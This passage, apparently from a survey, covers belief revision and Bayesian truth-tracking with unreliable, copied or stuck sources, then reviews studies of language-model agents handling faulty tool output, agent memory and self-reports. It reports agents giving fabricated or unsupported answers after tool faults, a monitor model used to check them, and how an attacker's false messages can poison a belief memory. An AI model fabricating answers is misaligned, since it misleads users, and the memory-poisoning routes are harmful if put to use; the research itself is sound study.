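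I1 concerns a single report that is repeated. Schwind, Everaere and Konieczny, in *Truth-Tracking by Iterated Belief Change* (2026), ask whether improvement operators also lead an agent to the truth when true and false reports arrive together. They argue that the success postulate prevents this because it requires the agent to believe the latest report, even when that report is false. In the running example, this makes the agent wrong after one in five of the tool's reports, however long the stream is.

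In their model, each report picks out a set of worlds, and it is correct if the true world is in the set. They call the source reliable if, for some fixed margin ε above zero, every report satisfies this condition for every world w other than the true one:

P(the report includes the true world) − P(the report includes w) ≥ ε

A source can meet this condition even if most of its reports are wrong. If each report includes the true world with probability 0.10 and every other world with probability 0.05, the source is reliable with a margin of 0.05. Schwind and colleagues also assume that each report includes each world independently of the other worlds and the other reports.

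Under these assumptions, the probability that the agent singles out the true world approaches 1 as reports accumulate, whatever finite ranks it started with. Delgrande's theorem similarly requires a nonzero probability. The proof uses the gap between the rank of the true world and that of a rival. A report that includes the true world but not the rival widens the gap by x, one that includes the rival but not the true world narrows it by x, and any other report leaves it unchanged. The gap therefore grows by at least xε per report on average, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that it falls far short of this. With x = 1, ε = 0.2 and equal initial ranks, the probability that the gap is still 10 or less is at most 0.61 after 100 reports, 0.11 after 200 and 0.0003 after 500.

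The tool in the running example violates the independence assumption, because a report of "true" includes one world and excludes the other. But the proof only needs reports to be independent of each other, so the result still applies, with a margin of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If x is 1 and the claim is true, the gap changes exactly as the lead does in the random walk.

The reliability condition is more restrictive when reports cover only part of what the agent wants to know. Suppose a sensor reports whether there is a fire but not where it is. Its reports don't distinguish a world with a fire in the kitchen from one with a fire in the bedroom, so the margin between those worlds is zero. The agent can learn that there is a fire, but not which room it is in.

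Since the theorem concerns the long run, Schwind and colleagues also ran simulations to see how many reports an agent needs. They used six yes-or-no questions, which make 64 worlds. The agent started with every world at rank 0 and used an x of 1. Each result averages 1,000 random streams. They counted the agent as converged once it had singled out the true world 50 times in a row, and recorded the step at which that streak began. When the true world was 20 percentage points more likely than each rival to appear in a report, convergence took fewer than 50 steps on average. With a 10-point difference it took no more than about 200, and with a 5-point difference it took longer.

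Convergence was slowest when the true world appeared in about half the reports. It was surprisingly fast when the true world seldom appeared, because the rival worlds appeared even less often. Schwind and colleagues note that their procedure may exaggerate this effect. It discarded and redrew any report that included no worlds, which may have favored the true world.

The agent in these simulations does not need to know how reliable the source is, which makes the method attractive when nobody has measured q. But it cannot require a probability of 0.95 before believing a claim. Like the agent that counts penalty points, it believes the first report on an open question, and the theorem does not rule out the early errors this can cause.

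### Error-free streams and learning from examples

Earlier work on finding the truth by revision mostly assumed that reports contain no errors. In *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019) study whether an agent's belief eventually settles permanently on the true world, given an endless stream that includes every true observation and no false ones. Conditioning and lexicographic revision both succeed whenever any method could, if the initial plausibility order is suitable. Sometimes a suitable order has no most plausible world. For example, if each report gives an upper limit on an unknown whole number, the agent should guess the highest number still allowed, so it has to treat every number as less plausible than the next.

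Natural revision, which promotes only the most plausible worlds that fit the report, can fail even when every report is true. Suppose an agent knows that the adder, the multiplier or both are broken. It considers it most plausible that only the adder is broken, then that only the multiplier is, then that both are. In fact both are broken, and the agent keeps receiving accurate reports about each part. After each report, it believes that only the part just reported on is broken. Lexicographic revision reaches the truth after one report about each part. Changing the initial order would not fix the problem, because natural revision would then fail in one of the two cases where only one part is broken.

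According to *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision* (2023), confirmation bias can stop an agent from finding the truth even when its information is accurate, but the agent can overcome this if every true report recurs infinitely often. *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth* (2011) studies the conditions under which an agent's beliefs stabilize on the truth when it receives truthful information that may itself be about beliefs.

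Baltag and colleagues allow errors in what they call fair streams, which contain only finitely many errors, each corrected by a later report. Conditioning fails on these streams because a single false report permanently eliminates the true world. Lexicographic revision succeeds because a correction removes all trace of the error, as DP2 requires. The same feature lets one wrong report cancel four correct ones, but in a fair stream the wrong reports eventually stop. A tool with 0.8 reliability keeps making mistakes, so its stream is not fair, and an agent that uses lexicographic revision keeps changing its mind.

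Machine learning often involves noisy streams, in which some training examples have the wrong label. In *Iterated Belief Change as Learning* (2025), Schwind, Inoue and colleagues built a classifier from the operator that adds 1 to ranks. A positive example makes its own description more plausible and boosts other descriptions less the more they differ from it. A negative example does the reverse, favoring the descriptions least like it. The classifier labels a new case positive if its rank is at or below a cutoff chosen to fit the training data.

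On 58 public datasets, this method performed about as well as Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that applies Bayes' theorem as if the features of each case were independent. This may be because both methods add up a separate contribution from each feature. The new method was less accurate than more advanced ones such as neural networks, but slightly better than the others at finding positive cases. The order of the training examples doesn't affect what it learns, and one mislabeled example can only shift the ranks a little.

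## Repeated reports that share an error

The agent in the running example accepts the claim after four agreeing reports because four separate mistakes would be unlikely. If a single fault can affect all four reports, their agreement is weaker evidence. For example, ten websites may repeat the same news story, and a thermometer in direct sunlight reads too high every time.

When reports share an error, the agent cannot multiply their separate likelihood ratios, so it needs a single ratio for the whole sequence. The way the reports are connected determines whether this ratio keeps growing as they accumulate.

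### Copied reports

Suppose the tool produces the first report and every later report copies it. Once the agent has seen the first report, the copies are certain to agree with it whether the claim is true or false, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1. The ratio for the whole sequence stays at 4, and the claim's probability is still 0.31 after a hundred reports.

Copying can also be partial. Suppose each later report has a 50% chance of copying the first one and is otherwise an independent reading. After a first report of "true", each later report is "true" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the claim is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. Each later report of "true" therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and the agent needs 11 reports to accept the claim.

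### One fixed answer

A source may also give its own answer afresh each time, but always from the same stored information. Suppose a database contains one entry about the claim, and the entry is wrong with probability e, which is below one half. The agent queries the database repeatedly over a poor connection that sometimes garbles the reply. Let x be the probability of the replies it receives if the entry is "true", and y their probability if the entry is "false". The likelihood ratio for the whole sequence is

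((1 − e)x + ey) / (ex + (1 − e)y)

The ratio is highest when y is 0, meaning the replies leave no doubt about the entry. Then x cancels out and the ratio is (1 − e) / e. Further queries can make the agent surer of what the entry is, but not of whether it is correct.

For example, suppose e is 0.1 and the connection reverses one reply in eight. A single reply is then correct with probability 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8, so it is as reliable as the tool. The first reply of "true" raises the claim's probability from 0.1 to 0.31. The second raises it to 0.46 and the third to 0.49, but no number of replies can raise it above 0.5. The agent could reach its acceptance threshold of 0.95 only if the entry had less than about a 0.6% chance of being wrong.

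### A tool that may be stuck

Now suppose the tool has a 1% chance of being stuck, in which case it always reports "true". Otherwise it works normally, with a reliability of 0.8 and independent errors. The likelihood ratio for n reports of "true" in a row is

(0.99 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.01)

The 0.01 in each sum is the contribution of a stuck tool, which produces the same reports whether the claim is true or false.

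| Reports of "true" in a row | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim | Probability that the tool is stuck | Probability of the claim if no fault is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 13.0 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 28.8 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 35.9 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 32.4 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 0.56 | 0.48 | Above 0.9999 |
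| 20 | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.90 | Above 0.9999 |

The agent's confidence peaks at 0.80 after four reports and then falls back towards 0.1, so it never accepts the claim. Because a working tool sometimes makes mistakes even about true claims, it reports "true" twenty times in a row for only about 1% of them. After twenty "true" reports, the agent should suspect that the tool is stuck, in which case its reports are no evidence for the claim.

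A stuck tool could not have produced a report of "false". If the eleventh report is "false", the agent therefore knows that the tool works and that the "true" reports outnumber the "false" ones by nine. The claim's probability rises from 0.56 to above 0.9999.

An unbroken run of "true" reports can reach the threshold only if the chance of a stuck tool is at most about 0.16%. If that chance is 0.1%, the agent accepts the claim after the fifth report but suspends judgment again after the eighth.

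Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same rise and fall when they modelled police line-ups. They took their error rates from an experiment in which witnesses failed to pick out the culprit 48% of the time, and they estimated that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect 13% of the time. They assumed that 1% of line-ups are so badly run that each witness picks the suspect with probability 0.9, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If the prior probability of guilt is 0.5, confidence in guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

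They connect this to a Talmudic rule that a defendant was acquitted if every judge of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, found him guilty. In their model, requiring at least one dissenting vote makes a conviction considerably more reliable. They acknowledge that the exact figures are unlikely to be right because real judges talk to each other.

Gunn and colleagues point out that confidence eventually rises again after this fall if a faulty test still carries some information. Suppose the faulty tool reports "true" for 99% of true claims and 90% of false ones, rather than for every claim. The claim's probability then peaks at 0.86, falls to 0.63 after 23 reports of "true", and rises again as the faulty tool's weak evidence accumulates. It reaches the threshold after 54 reports.

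A very rare fault can still matter when an agent wants to be extremely sure. Cryptographic software often uses the Rabin–Miller test to check that a number is prime. Each round of the test wrongly passes a composite number with probability at most 1/4, so 64 rounds should reduce the chance of error to at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But a memory error could make the program pass every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ after a month without a restart. More rounds cannot reduce the chance of error below that, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended limit.

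They recommend that a rule requiring a minimum level of agreement also set a maximum. This makes sense for an agent that only counts reports. An agent that accounts for the fault when calculating the claim's probability doesn't need a separate maximum, because the probability already falls when agreement is too high.

An observer who believes that the tool works as advertised may think such an agent is ignoring good evidence. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) studies when updating that looks irrational in this way is really Bayesian updating by someone who doubts the information's stated reliability.

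### Learning how far to trust a source

The agent with the possibly stuck tool learns about the tool and the claim at the same time. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) analyze a more extreme version, in which an instrument is perfect with probability r and otherwise a randomizer. A randomizer gives a positive report with probability a, whether or not the claim is true, and each of its reports is independent of the others.

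An r of 0.6 and an a of 0.5 describe the earlier version of the running example's tool that works 60% of the time and otherwise answers at random. One report from it has the usual effect, but a second does not. Here is what happens when the agent hears "true" repeatedly from one such source, or once each from several sources whose faults are independent:

| Reports of "true" | One source: claim | One source: source is perfect | Separate sources: claim | Separate sources: each source is perfect |
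|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

The first report lowers the agent's trust in the source because the claim was improbable and a perfect source would probably have denied it. When a second source agrees, the claim becomes more probable, and so does the hypothesis that the first source is perfect. The agent accepts the claim after four separate sources report it, but needs seven reports if they all come from a single source. Those repeated reports raise the claim's probability mainly by showing that the source is not a randomizer.

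### When separate sources beat repetition

The variety-of-evidence thesis says that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a claim more strongly. Bovens and Hartmann showed that in their model this is not always true. Two positive reports from separate instruments are better than two from the same instrument if and only if

2(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1

In the table's example the left side is 0.4, so separate sources are better. Repetition is better when the agent has little initial trust in an instrument and a randomizer would seldom give a positive report, because two positive reports from one instrument are then hard to explain unless it is perfect. In an example from Bovens and Hartmann, r and a are both 0.2 and the instruments test a consequence of a hypothesis. That consequence has a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. If the hypothesis starts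 with a probability of 0.5, two positive reports from one instrument raise it to 0.80, while one report from each of two instruments raises it to 0.77.

François Claveau objects that few unreliable sources behave like this. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau 2013), he imagines computing the correlation between unemployment benefits and unemployment twice from the same data. If the data are misleading, both results will be wrong in the same way. He therefore replaces the randomizer with a source that has a constant bias towards one answer. A second report from the same source adds nothing, and an independent source is always better. With the same r and a, the first report is as strong as before, so in the running example the claim stays at 0.31. This is the fixed-answer case again, with an e of 0.2 and a perfect connection.

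Claveau's real example is the OPERA experiment in Italy, which in 2011 seemed to detect neutrinos traveling faster than light. He argues that repeating it with an identical setup would have impressed nobody, because physicists suspected a systematic error. A second group, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam from the CERN laboratory but a different detector, so its measurement could expose a fault in OPERA's detector but not one in the beam. The cause turned out to be a defect in OPERA's equipment.

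Most sources are partly independent in this way, and Claveau found that the thesis again has exceptions for such sources. Making two biased sources more independent can weaken the support they give, but only if the agent initially gives each source less than an 18% chance of being reliable. An agent could reasonably ignore sources it trusts so little.

The exceptions are harder to dismiss when "varied" means testing different consequences of the claim. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier consider a source that is reliable with probability 0.75 and otherwise biased, with a one-third chance that the bias makes it always say "yes". The claim has a prior probability of 0.5 and two possible consequences, which might be two rare symptoms of a disease. Each consequence has a probability of 0.33 if the claim is true and 0.01 if it is false. When the source reports one consequence,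 the probability of the claim rises to 0.79. When the same source also reports the other, it falls to 0.67. The two consequences seldom occur together even if the claim is true, so both reports are more likely to come from a source that always says "yes" than from a reliable one.

Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". *Variety of Evidence* (2020) defends it with a different, entropy-based definition of variety, under which it holds in many of the models examined there. For an agent with noisy tools, the choice between repetition and variety depends mainly on the kind of error that could occur. Repetition helps against errors that vary from one reading to the next. If the error would be the same every time, the agent needs another source or another way to test this one.

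One such test is a question whose answer the agent already knows. Suppose the possibly stuck tool has reported "true" ten times, leaving the claim's probability at 0.56. Asking the tool about a different claim, which the agent knows to be false, is then more useful than any number of further reports of "true" about the original claim. If the tool correctly reports "false", it is not stuck, and the probability of the original claim rises above 0.9999. If it reports "true", the probability that it is stuck rises from 0.48 to 0.82, and that of the original claim falls to 0.26.

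An agent may be able to correct for a bias that is constant across cases. In *The Price of a Familiar Perspective* (2026), each source has a fixed slant that affects its reports about a changing situation. A reader who has learned the slant can subtract it from later reports. This correction is impossible for a stuck tool, because its reports contain no information about the claim.

### Logics of trust and expertise

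The models so far measure trust with probabilities. AGM models of trust instead represent which questions a source is competent to answer. In *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision*, Booth and Hunter (2018) group together the possible worlds that the agent does not trust the source to tell apart. When the source reports A, the agent revises by the claim that the actual world is in a group containing at least one world where A is true.

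In their example, a doctor tells a patient that he has a throat infection and that the jewel in his necklace is not a diamond. The patient trusts the doctor to distinguish worlds where he is sick from worlds where he is not, but not to recognize diamonds. Both groups of worlds include some where the jewel is not a diamond, so the remark about the jewel rules nothing out, and the patient accepts only the diagnosis. This is a form of selective revision, and the success postulate fails for the same reason as before. If the groups stay the same, repeating the remark has no effect either.

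The groups can also represent a source that sees the right evidence but may misread it. Suppose a lamp is bright if both its batteries work, dim if one does and off if neither does. You believe that your own battery works, and an opponent supplied the other. The opponent tests the lamp in private and announces that his battery works. You do not believe him, because he may have seen a dim light and wrongly inferred that his battery was the one working. If he announces instead that his battery is dead, you believe him. Booth and Hunter note that he could convince you that his battery works by claiming that both do, since you trust him to recognize a bright light. Their method therefore handles limited competence, but a source willing to overstate its evidence can exploit it.

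Booth and Hunter's agent must already know what each source is good at. Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Who's the Expert?*, have the agent infer this from the reports. For example, a reliable blood test shows that patient 1 has a condition. Dr. A reports that patient 2 has it too, and Dr. B disagrees. The agent then learns that Dr. A had said patient 1 did not have the condition. Dr. A is therefore not an expert on the condition, so an agent that trusts sources unless it has a reason not to will believe Dr. B about patient 2. As with the check on a known falsehood, a report about one case changes what the agent believes about another. Singleton and Booth assume that all sources are honest, that experts are always right, and that a source's expertise is the same in every case.

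They also consider what should happen when a source repeats the same report about the same case. Under their Duplicate-removal postulate, the repetition changes nothing. Methods that start with a fixed plausibility order and rule out worlds satisfy this postulate if they meet some basic conditions. Another of their methods, which adds up penalty points for each report, violates it. Duplicate-removal is right for a copied report or a fixed answer but wrong for a tool that takes a fresh reading each time, so the agent has to know which kind of repetition it faces.

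The penalty method has an advantage of its own. Suppose two sources disagree about one case, and one of them then reports on a second case. Singleton and Booth prove that, under some reasonable conditions, methods with a fixed order cannot always accept this new report, even when nothing the agent believes counts against it. The penalty method can, because it assumes that sources tend to speak about things they understand. But this means that a source can gain trust just by making more reports, even if nobody has checked them. That would be a poor reason to trust one automated tool over another, since such tools can produce any number of reports.

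Both theories treat trust as all or nothing for each question, so neither can represent a 1% chance of a fault. Some related work comes closer to doing so. *A System for Updating Trust and Performing Belief Revision* (Hunter and Tadey, 2023) presents software that adjusts the strength of trust in a source according to the accuracy of its past reports. *Joint Trust for Belief Revision* (Hunter and Booth) defines trust in a group of agents that report the same information.

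### What the agent has to represent

An agent that stores only the number of "true" and "false" reports cannot distinguish between seven readings from one source and one reading from each of seven sources. It must record the source of each report, and also the order or pattern of a source's answers if these show how the source behaves, as in the salary survey, where a change of pattern revealed a different kind of exaggerator.

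Source names alone don't show whether reports are independent, because separate sources may depend on the same information. Suppose three tools all query the database described earlier, and a fourth tool with a reliability of 0.8 has no connection to it. All four report "true". If the agent treats the reports as independent, it gives the claim a probability of 0.97 and accepts it. But the three tools that share a database have a combined likelihood ratio of 8.8, so the correct probability is 0.80.

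If the agent can consult several databases, each with an independent 10% chance of a wrong entry, each database can multiply the claim's odds by at most 9. One database can raise the claim's probability to at most 0.5, two to 0.9 and three to 0.988. The agent therefore needs at least three databases to accept the claim, however many times it queries each one.

The agent must also give some probability to a fault before it sees any sign of one. Otherwise even a thousand identical reports will not make it suspicious. It does not need to know the exact fault rate, because for a single tool only the agent's average estimate of the rate matters.

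Ignoring a small chance of a fault can lead an agent to accept too many false claims. Suppose the agent checks 1,000 claims, each with a prior of 0.1, and the tool is stuck for 1% of them. If the agent ignores this possibility, it accepts a claim when "true" reports outnumber "false" ones by four. It accepts all 100 true claims and about 12.5 false ones, nine of them because the tool was stuck. About 11% of the claims it accepts are false, more than twice the share its threshold is supposed to allow.

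An agent that allows for the fault accepts a claim only after it has seen at least one report of "false" and the "true" reports lead by four. It accepts 99 of the true claims and about 2.6 false ones, and misses the one true claim for which the tool is stuck. When the tool works, the agent needs about nine reports on average to accept a true claim, instead of about seven.

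## How language-model agents treat unreliable tool output

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call, reads the results and repeats this until it finishes its task. The tools might query a database, fetch a web page or run tests on code, and any of them can return a wrong answer. Developers seldom build Bayes' theorem or the AGM postulates into these agents, so researchers need experiments to find out which theory the agents resemble. In studies from 2025 and 2026, models that reasoned before answering could calculate posteriors almost exactly if the prompt supplied all the probabilities. But when a tool returned a plausible wrong value without an error message, agents often accepted it at once, as an AGM agent would.

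### When the prompt supplies the probabilities

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested language models in invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave a prior over the classes and each experiment's exact distribution of results for each class. The model chose experiments one at a time and stated a probability for each class after each result. Models that answered without reasoning soon drifted far from the correct posteriors. They also used these faulty beliefs to choose experiments, and ended up giving the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian program did.

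Three recent open models came close to the exact posteriors with reasoning turned on. Models sometimes gave results from simulations they had not run in harder worlds, where the probabilities have no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the Bayesian program once it could run Python code.

These successes occurred within a single conversation. When Filbry and colleagues asked about related events in separate conversations, most sets of answers broke the laws of probability, for example by giving a narrower outcome a higher probability than a broader one that included it. Gemini's answers did so in only 10% of cases when the questions were asked in one conversation. An agent that starts each task in a new conversation therefore can't rely on the model to give the same prior each time.

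*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families before instruction tuning and found that the larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with the theorem.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested what models choose as well as what they say. A model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user, learned which flight the user preferred, and repeated this for five rounds. It had to infer the user's tastes, such as a preference for cheap flights, from these choices. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations on new sets of flights, where guessing would score 33%:

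| | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| Human participants | 39 | 47 |
| Bayesian program | 58 | 81 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the correct answers | 50 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian program's guesses | 57 | 76 |

Training on the Bayesian program's guesses improved the model more than training on the correct answers did, although many of the early guesses were wrong. The training also raised Gemma's accuracy on other tasks, from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels and from 54% to 73% at recommending products in an online shop.

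Qiu and colleagues also asked models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5, then calculated the best flight from those ratings. The flights chosen this way were generally more accurate than the models' own recommendations, so the models did not make full use of the beliefs they could state.

The Bayesian program updates by checking which preferences are compatible with each choice, which suits a user who never makes mistakes. Real people sometimes chose flights that contradicted their stated preferences, and the trained models did better with them than the program did. But the experiment did not test whether a model can learn how reliable a source is.

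A Bayesian agent must also pass two tests that can be run without knowing the correct posterior. Its current probability must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later, and its predictions must not depend on the order of exchangeable observations. According to *Everything Is Prediction*, language models pass these tests only partly, and their predictions change with the order of the examples in the prompt. This order effect is weaker than the one in the recency objection to AGM, since an AGM agent always accepts the latest report.

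### When a tool gives no warning

Real tools rarely come with a stated reliability. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 tasks with simulated tools for jobs such as booking travel and managing files. In most trials, one tool call returned either an explicit error or a corrupted value in the right format, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error but only 58.8% of those with a corrupted value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded. An agent's problem report about a normal-looking result is therefore noisy evidence of corruption, with a likelihood ratio of 0.588 / 0.268, or about 2.2. If one such result in ten is corrupted, a problem report raises the probability of corruption from 10% to about 20%, and no report lowers it only to about 6%.

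For one pair of models, Kraishan added an instruction to check briefly whether each result was what the agent expected. The pair's detection rate for corrupted values barely changed, from 60.6% without the instruction to 59.6% with it. An earlier study by Sun and colleagues found that a short disclaimer helped, but in that study the models judged a single output on request instead of having to notice a fault during a task.

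The share of faults that reasoning models noticed was 9.3 percentage points lower than for ordinary models from the same families, although reasoning models changed their next action more often. They were no more likely than the ordinary models to complete the task the way they would have without the fault.

Kraishan inferred detection from what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault but did not mention it counted as having missed it. Judged by the agents' actions, corrupted values seemed to make little difference. After a corrupted value, the simulated environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs ended in the same state as each other 63.3% of the time. But an agent can leave the environment in the right state and still give the user a wrong number.

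Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded the final answers instead. They ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases, for a total of 2,100 runs with a planned fault. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars when the correct figure was 48,750. The table gives the outcomes for some of the faults, as percentages of runs:

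| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong or unsupported answer | Admitted failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Malformed output | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Timeout | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Permission denied | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |

The model also mattered, but less than the type of fault. DeepSeek-V4 gave wrong or unsupported answers in 5.5% of runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0% and Llama 3.1 8B in 25.9%. All four agents tested were weaker than the Claude models that Kaynar and colleagues used to supervise and grade them, so these rates may not hold for the best models.

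Before the faulty call, the agent usually held no belief about the revenue figure. AGM's vacuity postulate alone requires an agent to accept the first report on an open question, and many of these agents likewise accepted the first report they received. In 91% of runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once.

Repeating the call would not have helped much, because the tool was set up to return bad data every time. This is the fixed-answer case from the previous section, and the remedy is again to consult another source. Every task had another way to reach the answer. In Kraishan's experiment the fault occurred only once, so repeating the call would have returned the correct value. An agent can't tell from one normal-looking result which situation it is in.

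Kaynar and colleagues reduced the problem with a second model that monitored the agent and a program that checked its final answer against the tool output. Wrong or unsupported answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct ones rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. The program can catch a figure that appears in no tool output, or a sum that doesn't match the retrieved rows. However, if the tool returned only half a table, an accurate sum of those rows would pass, because the program compares the answer with the tool output and not with the facts.

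Neither experiment gave agents a false statement from another agent, or systematically tested tool output that contradicted something the model already firmly believed. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about when an agent would keep its earlier answer.

### When a reason no longer holds

An agent that learns a tool was faulty should stop relying on the tool's report but keep any conclusion that other evidence supports. In AGM theory, contraction removes a belief without adding its negation, which distinguishes it from revision.

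Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this with ten open-weight models. In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, so the model chooses B. The next message withdraws the priority. If B also has the highest score, the answer should stay the same. The other tasks involve tracking facts in short stories (bAbI) and logical inference (FOLIO and ProofWriter). The table gives average accuracy in percent, with results for brief written reasoning in brackets:

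| Task | Before the withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100 | 46.7 (74.5) | 93.1 (91.8) |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 (79.8) | 56.4 (80.1) |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 (53.5) | 81.3 (80.9) |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 (41.2) | 42.3 (58.4) |

On three of the four tasks, models did worse when the answer should have stayed the same. They often treated the loss of a reason for a conclusion as a reason against that conclusion. In the earlier stuck-tool example, this would be like learning of the fault and lowering the claim's probability below its original 0.1 instead of just returning it to that value.

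Telling models to review the remaining evidence improved accuracy on the unchanged answers by just 3.2 points on average. Further training on a task helped much more, but the gains carried over only modestly to other tasks.

These results concern answers to questions, not actions with tools. Each test asks the same question before and after the withdrawal, so the results also don't show whether models keep unrelated beliefs. Park and colleagues list other benchmarks for related problems. Belief-R tests whether models revise or keep a conclusion when new premises arrive, and STALE tests whether agents act on memories that later observations have invalidated.

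### Memories that store beliefs

An agent's belief set is hard to identify. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an agent's beliefs may be spread across stored notes, retrieved text, summaries and the model's parameters. A separate memory at least gives a revision rule something definite to revise.

Young Bin Park's *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a commercial memory system he designed to satisfy AGM postulates. The agent stores a belief, such as "the client prefers warm tones", as a version of a named item. If the client later prefers cool tones, Kumiho adds a new version linked to the old one and moves the "current" label to the new version. Ordinary searches then ignore the old version, but people can still inspect or restore it. The agent's beliefs are the contents of the labeled versions, but not all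 of their logical consequences.

Kumiho keeps the success postulate for every input, so the latest report stored under an item becomes the current belief, however many earlier reports it contradicts. Kumiho can record a belief's source, but its revision rule doesn't use the source's reliability. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of belief change, lists this "full epistemic deference" to new information among the criticisms of AGM. The language model can decline to store a doubtful report, which is Gärdenfors's defense of success, but the tool experiments suggest that it often fails to recognize such reports.

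Park claims to prove five AGM postulates and two related ones for contraction, and leaves superexpansion and subexpansion open. Kumiho also passed all 49 of his automated test scenarios. But his color-preference example conflicts with his proof of vacuity. In his logic, two different stored facts never contradict each other, so vacuity requires the agent to keep both "warm tones" and "cool tones", but Kumiho drops "warm tones". A rule that each item can have only one value would make the two contradictory, but his proof of consistency relies on different stored facts never contradicting each other.

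The two contraction postulates allow an agent giving up one belief to remove another only if the other helps support the first. When Kumiho removes a belief, it also removes everything else stored in the same version, related or not. Park concedes in the proof that restoring one of these other beliefs "does not by itself restore" the contracted one. Storing one belief per item, which Kumiho permits, would avoid this problem.

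Other designs give up the AGM success postulate and store uncertainty. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticizes memory systems that turn noisy observations into settled conclusions. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested a memory system called Nous, which keeps a probability for each possible value of an attribute, such as a person's employer, and updates those probabilities by Bayes' theorem. On questions about ordinary long conversations, Nous did no better than a rule that keeps only the latest value, because the conversations rarely contained conflicting statements of different reliability.

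Singh then wrote 60 scenarios with such conflicts and had a language model estimate each statement's reliability from its wording, so that "confirmed" counted for more than "maybe". In four of the five types of scenario, Nous was right every time, the latest-value rule was right 67% of the time, and a language model that read all the statements was right 90% of the time. In the fifth type, the false statements sounded confident and the true ones hesitant, and Nous was always wrong. Its perfect score therefore depends on confident statements being true, as Singh had made them in the other four types.

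An attacker can also write confidently, so Singh capped each statement's reliability according to its channel. In a simulation, 50 false messages from a channel with a reliability of 0.2 never overturned a belief based on four trusted reports. But with two possible values, a reliability of 0.2 gives a likelihood ratio of 1/4, so Nous treats each message as evidence *against* the claim it contains. The same happens to true corrections from distrusted channels. When they came through a channel capped at 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. A channel that carries no information should have a ratio of 1, which here means a reliability of 0.5.

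The protection failed once the channel's reliability rose above about 0.55, because Nous counts every message as new evidence. At 0.6, fifty copies of one false message would multiply its odds by more than 600 million. The protection also failed when a trusted tool passed on the attacker's message, unless the memory traced the message to its original source, which Singh simulated but did not build.

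## How accurate language models' reports about themselves are

Users ask language models about themselves as well as about the world. They ask a model how confident it is, whether it would follow a harmful instruction, or why it gave an answer. To use the reply as evidence, a listener needs to know how often the model reports something about itself when it is true (the hit rate) and when it is false (the false-alarm rate). The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the report's likelihood ratio.

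To estimate these rates, researchers need a record of the truth that doesn't come from the model's own answers. They usually create the internal states they ask about, so they know when those states are present. For behavior, they can put the model in the same situation many times and count what it does. In such tests, some models detect tampering with their internal states, with few false alarms but many misses. These models' predictions of their own behavior match other models' behavior about as well as their own.

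### Detecting an injected concept

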